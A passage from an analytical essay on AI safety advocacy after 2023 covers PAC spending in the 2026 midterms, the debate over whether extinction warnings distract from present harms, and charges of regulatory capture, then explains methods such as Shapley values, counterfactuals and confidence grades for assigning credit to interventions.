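After that race, Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI's staff. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on Florida's new governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

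Public First spent more than $63 million in total and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These rates don't measure influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

Political spending by the safety side may also have unwanted effects. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that fear of hostile advertisements will silence politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with its advocates on other questions. He gives a hypothetical example of such a politician. If a legislator admitted to dropping a proposal for this reason, that would be evidence of the effect.

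Leicht was right that a rich and organised opposition would form, and the White House listened to it for more than a year. But the early campaign probably caused only a small part of that opposition, and the opposition failed to stop the main state safety laws. Any loss of credibility seems to have been temporary, since the AI-enabled attacks of 2026 made warnings about dangerous systems much less speculative. Building institutions wasn't a safe alternative in Washington either. The American institute lost its independence and most of its public role, even though it had no power to regulate anyone.

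### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 the editors of Nature objected to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* responds to that line. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI doomsday distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

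Hoes and Gilardi had participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

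The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second rise may be due to chance. In June, participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In one contrary result, from May, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. Without that correction, three or four of the 69 would be expected to pass a 5% test by luck even if none of the effects existed. In June they found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The June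 figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her caution is appropriate, because participants read five headlines once and could rate every danger as highly as they liked. Legislative committees, editors and foundations have limited hearing days, front-page space and money, so attention to one risk can leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, lists the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

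*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support in policy and public debate for the claim that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms, because attention to those harms held steady or grew while the warnings spread. This is only moderately reassuring. ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of AI risk, so interest in immediate harms could have grown and still been lower than it would have been without the warnings.

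Politicians' actions are better evidence of whether concern about extreme risks displaced other concerns. Biden's 2023 order covered bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Two years after the extinction statement, the senators who defeated the moratorium were still talking about deepfakes and robocalls. Bletchley is the best example of a shifted agenda, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with extreme dangers. Its organisers said that existing international bodies could handle the other risks. That is a reasonable defence for one summit, but not for a regulator or newspaper that consistently made the same choice.

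### Service to the companies

Some critics think talk of extinction advertises AI by making it seem powerful. A commentator on Flux asks why the people building AI are the ones raising the alarm ("Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork"), and suggests that company heads find it easier to discuss a hypothetical threat than to deal with AI's existing harms.

A company head might well have signed the extinction statement for free publicity or out of fear, so the signature is weak evidence for either motive. The publicity motive also fits Hinton and Bengio badly, since neither was selling an AI product. To measure the warnings' effect as publicity, a researcher could show them to a random half of a group of investors or customers. Hoes and Gilardi asked their May participants how powerful they thought AI was, but their main article gives no result for that question.

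If the warnings were advertising, they have not made AI popular. In the 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules. Data centres and fears about jobs explain much of this hostility, so the warnings can explain only part of it.

The other complaint is regulatory capture, here meaning that large firms use safety rules to burden smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing"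 (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei rejected the charge too (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), but Anthropic would have denied it whether or not it was true.

The companies' positions on bills are more informative. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Microsoft and Meta wanted to stop the states from regulating at all, and OpenAI's president helped finance the campaign against stricter laws. These companies should have wanted safety rules if the rules protected large developers. Legislators also exempted most start-ups from the bulk of SB 53's duties, and the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training the largest models. Sacks's claim about the states is also weak, because Anthropic gave SB 1047 only cautious support and can't have inspired more than a few of the 1,134 bills.

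Safety rules more plausibly favour Anthropic over OpenAI and other large rivals, since Anthropic already does much of what the rules require. Molly White, an independent researcher, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes its competitors safer. It would be evidence of harm if Anthropic had lobbied for a provision that burdened its rivals without reducing any risk.

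### Speeding up the race

People who worried about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with similar concerns. Safety researchers also helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. Critics can reasonably count all this against the early AI safety movement, but it happened before the letters and summits that began in 2023, so those can't have caused it.

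The equivalent claim about the later interventions is that they taught governments how powerful AI might become, and governments responded by trying to get it first. Leicht comes closest to describing this in the essay written after Paris, observing that world leaders had partly grasped AI's importance but were drawing the opposite conclusion to the one advocates wanted, and were competing harder for their "place in the sun". Trump wrote in his December 2025 order that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI.

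Leicht doesn't claim that the advocates caused this, and the dates suggest that they mostly didn't. Washington restricted chip exports to China before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT demonstrated AI's potential more convincingly than any letter. The change went the other way in Britain, where ministers turned their taskforce from national capability towards safety after the warnings. Musk had incorporated X.AI before the pause letter came out.

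The summits could more plausibly have sped up AI development. Britain created a regular meeting of political leaders on AI, and France then used its turn as host to promote investment, though investors were already paying attention to AI. A cabinet paper that cited the extinction warnings as a reason to spend more on computing power would be good evidence of an effect. As things stand, the chance that these interventions noticeably sped up AI development is perhaps one in twenty.

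### The case for being loud early

Defenders of early advocacy accept that it made enemies, but argue that opposition would have formed anyway. They say that campaigners who kept quiet until 2026 would have faced a richer, better organised industry that was used to having no rules. The example of crypto supports their argument.

They also argue that a crisis produces good rules only if somebody has prepared beforehand. Officials in a hurry pick up existing proposals from people they already trust. This fits Birkland's finding about accidents and policy windows, and SB 1047 may yet become such a proposal in California. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November 2026, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both, and its co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which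 overstates the effect of ten victories in a House of 435.

The defenders' best argument is that waiting until a danger is visible works only if people can recover from the first serious accident. Leicht concedes this, writing that anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. If there was a 10% chance that the first serious accident would be irreversible, cutting it to 9% would have justified a great deal of political ill will. So far, AI has caused alarming accidents but no catastrophe, and advocates have had a second chance to ask for rules, which nobody could have guaranteed in 2023.

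## Dividing credit and grading confidence

Leicht and the defenders of early advocacy agree on most of what happened after 2023 but disagree about how much of it the campaigners caused. Tracing the links between events narrows such disagreements but rarely ends them. An assessor still has to divide credit among several causes, estimate the size of the effect and say how sure she is. She also has to explain how she reached her conclusions so that others can check them.

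### When removing one cause changes nothing

Suppose a government will found an AI testing institute only if chatbots shock the public and somebody then presses for one. Pressure from either public letters or advisers inside the government would be enough. Chatbots do shock the public, the letter writers and the advisers both press for an institute, and it opens.

The simple counterfactual test removes one cause at a time. Without the shock there would be no institute, so the shock gets full credit. The letters get none, because the advisers would still have got their institute without them, and the advisers get none, because the letters would have been enough. But if both the letters and the advisers were removed, there would be no institute. The test is misleading when an outcome is overdetermined in this way, because each cause appears to have done nothing even though at least one of them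 was needed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes symmetrical overdetermination from pre-emption. In pre-emption, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other shoot. Her shot kills the dictator, who would have died anyway. In symmetrical overdetermination, both assassins shoot and both shots hit. An assessor can sometimes tell which of these happened. If the minister approved the advisers' plan before anyone published a letter, the letters resemble the assassin who never fired. That shows how the institute came about, but the advisers still made no counterfactual difference if the letters would have produced it a month later.

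In politics, though, pressure usually has only a chance of working. Suppose that, after the shock, the letters and the advisers each had a 70% chance of producing the institute on their own. If their chances were independent, together they had a 91% chance. Removing the letters lowers that to 70%, so the letters added 21 percentage points. They would have added less if the advisers had been more likely to succeed. The philosopher David Lewis adapted the counterfactual test to cases involving chance by asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the cause.

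### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. The assessor imagines the causes arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and in each order credits the cause that completes the conditions for the institute.

| Order of arrival | Cause that completes the conditions |
|---|---|
| Shock, letters, advisers | Letters |
| Shock, advisers, letters | Advisers |
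| Letters, shock, advisers | Shock |
| Letters, advisers, shock | Shock |
| Advisers, shock, letters | Shock |
| Advisers, letters, shock | Shock |

The shock completes the conditions in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The letters and the advisers get 1/6 each.

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value is a better measure of impact than the simple counterfactual. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented calculus, and vice versa, so by the counterfactual measure neither contributed anything. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The counterfactual measure can also give too much credit. If two donors each pay half the cost of a project worth 15 units of benefit, and it needs both donations, each can claim all 15, for a total of 30. Shapley shares always add up to the actual total, which is useful to a funder who finds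 the same institute listed as an achievement in ten annual reports.

Other rules give different answers. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2018) define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Only one fact, the presence of the advisers, would have to change before the letters mattered, so the letters' degree is 1/2.

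| Cause | Simple counterfactual | Shapley value | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Letters | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Advisers | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern's numbers add up to 2 because each measures how close a cause came to being decisive, not its share of a total. Their method can also account for which cause actually operated. If the advisers' plan had already gone through when the letters appeared, the letters' degree falls to 0 and the advisers keep their 1/2. The Shapley value would stay at 1/6 each, since it depends only on what each cause could have done. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) uses a different measure, for agents moving through a shared space. It assigns zero to each of two agents who trap a third between them, and the paper recommends measures of group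 responsibility for such cases.

Shapley shares also depend on who counts as a party. An assessor might treat a chatbot shock as background, since nobody can fund or thank it, and the letters' share then rises from 1/6 to 1/2. If she instead keeps the shock as a party and counts two advisers separately, either of whom would have been enough, the letters' share falls to 1/12, though the institute's history is the same. Sempere shows that results shift with the grouping, and a follow-up, *Shapley values II* (2020), collects cases in which the value is ambiguous or unintuitive. Anyone who publishes a Shapley share should also publish the list of parties.

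### Why a share of credit is a poor guide to funding

The Shapley value divides the credit for a joint result among the parties without counting any of it twice. It doesn't show what would have happened without the letters, or whether a donor should pay for more of them.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues for using it in funding decisions as well. The post's example is the three Western COVID-19 vaccines. Each seems to have had little counterfactual value, because the other two would have arrived anyway, but nobody thinks the work on them was worthless. A commenter replied that no team knew which vaccines would succeed, so each had a good chance of mattering when it started. A team certain that the other two would succeed should probably have done something else.

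The same commenter gave a numerical example. Three groups can each try to solve a problem, with a 50% chance of success. A solution is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The total expected gain after costs is 2 if one or two groups try, but 1 if all three do. Each group's Shapley value is then 1/3, so a group that acts whenever its value is positive will join in, even though the third attempt lowers the total gain. Another commenter replied that a positive value only means that acting beats doing nothing, and that a sensible group would also consider its alternatives. That is true, but to compare them properly, the group has to ask what its own attempt would add, which is its counterfactual value.

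The two sides came closest to agreement on timing. The Shapley value is more useful while other parties are still deciding, and can mislead once they have committed. If three open letters are already funded, a donor asked to fund a fourth should estimate what the fourth would add.

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected in 1984 to dividing a total among the people who produced it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates his argument with two people who together save two lives, when neither could have saved anyone alone and each would have acted regardless of the other. Each should count two lives, not one. If one of them left to save a single stranger, two people would die, but dividing the total would credit her with one life whether she stayed or left.

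Petersson writes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that cases of overdetermined harm were the main reason Parfit said we must look beyond the effects of single acts. But in *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew the claim that we sometimes need to consider what we do together, and said the mistake had been his own. An assessor needn't settle that dispute, as long as she says whether her number is a share of credit or an estimate of the difference an intervention made.

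### The value of an earlier start

Many of the plausible effects of the interventions since 2023 are changes of date. Suppose an assessor thinks that, without the letters, there is a 40% chance that the institute would have opened half a year later, a 40% chance that it would have opened two years later, and a 20% chance that it would not have opened within four years. Counting only the first four years, the expected gain is

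0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 institute-years.

The 20% case contributes 0.8 years, the same as the two-year delay, which is twice as likely. The 20% case is also the hardest guess to check. The table shows how the result changes with the guesses.

| Assumption | Expected gain in institute-years |
|---|---|
| Original guesses | 1.8 |
| Chances of 60%, 30% and 10% instead | 1.3 |
| Chances of 20%, 40% and 40% instead | 2.5 |
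| Original chances, but counting ten years, with no institute at all in the 20% case | 3.0 |
| A 50% chance that it would have opened on the same day anyway, and otherwise the original guesses | 0.9 |
| A later institute would have been 20% more useful per year | 1.4 |

These assumptions are all defensible, yet the highest result is more than three times the lowest. A donor can ignore the disagreement if a similar campaign would be worth its cost at 0.9 institute-years. If it would have to produce 2.5, she is relying mostly on the assumption that the institute would have taken years to appear without the campaign.

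The guesses about when the institute would otherwise have opened already allow for the advisers' efforts, so multiplying 1.8 by the letters' Shapley share of 1/6 would discount for the advisers twice.

The amount of safety an institute-year provides also varies. A new institute spends much of its first year hiring, so an early start helps most if a dangerous model appears while an institute founded later would still have been hiring. The British institute's quick assessment of Mythos in 2026 is an example of this benefit.

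### Whose word to discount

Guesses about what would have happened without an intervention usually depend on someone's account, and the people with the most to say often have something to gain.

An organisation raising funds will claim credit for a law it supported whether or not its support mattered, so its records of what it did are more useful than its account of the results. After one Washington advocacy group closed for lack of money, a former employee reported more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but admitted that nobody really knew what the group had achieved. The admission is fairly credible, although the employee still hoped donors would fund a successor. The employee also said that congressional offices had accepted the group's edits to three draft bills. That is a better claim than the number of meetings, because an assessor can check it by comparing the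 drafts.

Officials defending a legacy have a different bias. They tend to remember a decision as their own idea and describe it as foresight. Sunak's account of how the Bletchley summit began is useful for establishing who was in the room and when, which diaries can confirm, but less useful for explaining why he acted. A civil servant who worked on the same policy under two governments is probably less prone to this bias, having less of a legacy to defend.

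A movement's opponents often exaggerate its power, because a rich and sinister adversary helps them raise money too. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, has funded much AI safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, listed among its achievements that Politico had accused it of having "taken over Washington". The entry is partly a joke, but it shows that a movement's critics and supporters can gain from the same exaggeration. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is. A private memo showing that a lobbyist changed plans because of a letter would be stronger evidence.

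Insiders at companies and testing institutes know the most about whether a test changed a release, but contracts and secrecy rules often stop them from speaking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a test delayed a particular model, and only a 10% chance that anyone would publicly report such a delay if it happened. Hearing nothing would then lower the 30% only to about 28%. An assessor who can't get the full story may still learn something by asking a narrower question, such as whether the planned release date moved after the test. Otherwise, she needs someone with legal access to the records, such as a parliamentary committee, to review them and publish a conclusion without revealing the details.

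### Steps on the way and final results

Alexander's list also shows how easily a record of activity can be mistaken for a record of results. Alexander counted an achievement if effective altruists had funded it or done the work, so the criterion is participation. Alexander corrected for other people's efforts only once, claiming half of the about 800 million chickens that campaigns had moved out of cages, because some of the groups were outside the movement. The AI entries have no such correction. In one, Alexander writes that the movement helped the Biden administration act on AI, "probably, I have no secret knowledge".

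The list mixes final results with steps that might lead to them. Its estimate of 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria, is a final result. The AI entries include seats on OpenAI's board, help in creating Britain's taskforce, and OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its resources on aligning future superintelligent systems. Any of these might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but in 2023 nobody could know whether it would. One critic judged that eight of the eleven AI entries described the movement's influence rather than gains in safety. Another reader objected that founding a research field, one of the eight, is different from holding power, since a founder can lose all influence over what follows. The objection is fair, but founding a field doesn't by itself show that the risk of catastrophe fell.

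In a forum thread linking to the list (Pablo, 2023), Eli Lifland made the more serious objection that Alexander had barely compared the sizes of the AI achievements or argued that they were good on balance, and that some, including the founding of Anthropic, might be harmful. Lifland calculated that saving 200,000 lives is equivalent to cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.0025 percentage points, counting only people alive today. If the founding of Anthropic raised or lowered that risk by even 0.01 points, it would matter more than saving all the lives on the list. Lifland still thought the movement had probably done more good than harm.

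Alexander was answering people who said effective altruists had done nothing but cause scandals. A list of activities is a reasonable reply to them, but it is poor evidence for a donor who wants to know what difference the money made.

In April 2026 there was a similar argument on a forum for effective altruists. A former journalist who had dismissed worries about AI in 2015 wrote that this had been a mistake. A sceptic replied that predicting AI's importance isn't the same as changing its course, and that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators, training programmes and progress in research. Another reader complained that the two sides were talking past each other. The defenders had mostly shown that these things existed,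 but the sceptic had asked whether they would have existed anyway and whether they had reduced the risk.

One defender conceded that the examples came from the middle of the chain, but argued that nobody could have prevented an AI disaster yet because AI had not been able to cause one. That is a good reason to measure intermediate steps, but not to leave out the counterfactual. We can ask whether an institute would have had fewer staff without the movement long before we can ask whether it prevented a disaster.

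Intermediate steps are more useful as signs of what may happen next. *Have we already lost?* (2026) treats the survival of government institutes and company safety teams as a reason for optimism. This is sensible as long as nobody mistakes survival for lasting success, since the American institute lost most of its public role within months.

### A scale of confidence

Words like "helped" and "contributed" let people claim credit without saying how sure they are. Four grades of confidence are enough for most purposes, if each has a criterion that another person can check.

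| Grade | Criterion | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Records or independent witnesses confirm the main links, and evidence shows that no serious rival cause would have produced the same outcome by the same date | Above 90% |
| Probable | Some evidence is much easier to explain if the claim is true, and no rival explains the whole record as well | 65–90% |
| Open | The dates and motives fit the claim, but a rival explains the record about as well | 35–65% |
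| Unlikely | A rival explains the record better, or a proper search failed to find a link that should have left traces | Below 35% |

When an assessor's probability and her evidence support different grades, she should publish the lower one. If she feels 95% sure of a claim but can cite only dates and motives, she should grade it "open".

A confidence grade applies to one claim about one outcome. An assessor might find it probable that the letters led to an institute being set up a year earlier, but still not know whether the institute made a catastrophe less likely. A well-supported claim can also describe a trivial effect, so the assessor should publish the grade alongside a range for the expected gain.

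### Two assessors and one claim

Ana and Ben, two hypothetical assessors, examine the claim that the government would have opened its institute at least a year later without the letters. They have the same three pieces of evidence and estimate a likelihood ratio for each.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 25% |
| A diary shows that the minister asked for options two days after reading the letters | 3 | 2 |
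| A memo shows that advisers had proposed an institute a month before the letters | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A retired official says the letters won over the finance ministry | 3 | 1.5 |
| Final probability | 75% | 20% |

Ana's ratios multiply to 4.5, which moves her odds from 3:2 against the claim to 3:1 in favour. Ben's multiply to 0.75, which moves his odds from 3:1 against to 4:1 against. Ana grades the claim probable and Ben grades it unlikely.

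Neither Ana nor Ben has been careless. Ben starts from a lower estimate because most open letters change nothing. He thinks the memo shows that the institute was already on its way, whereas Ana has seen many such memos lead to nothing. Ben also gives less weight to the retired official, who now sits on the board of the group that organised the letters.

They should publish the exact claim, both sets of numbers, the reasons for them, and the evidence that would change their minds, which here is the finance ministry's file on the advisers' proposal. If the file shows that the ministry had refused to pay before the letters came out, and both assessors think this is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, Ana would rise to about 97% and Ben to about 71%. If it shows that the ministry had already approved the money, and both think this is twenty times as likely if the claim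 is false as if it is true, Ana would fall to about 13% and Ben to about 1%.

Averaging Ana's and Ben's current figures gives about 48%, which would make the claim look undecided and hide that one file could settle most of their disagreement. They should publish both grades until somebody obtains the file. A donor who can't wait can work out her decision once with each figure, and she doesn't need the file if the answer is the same.
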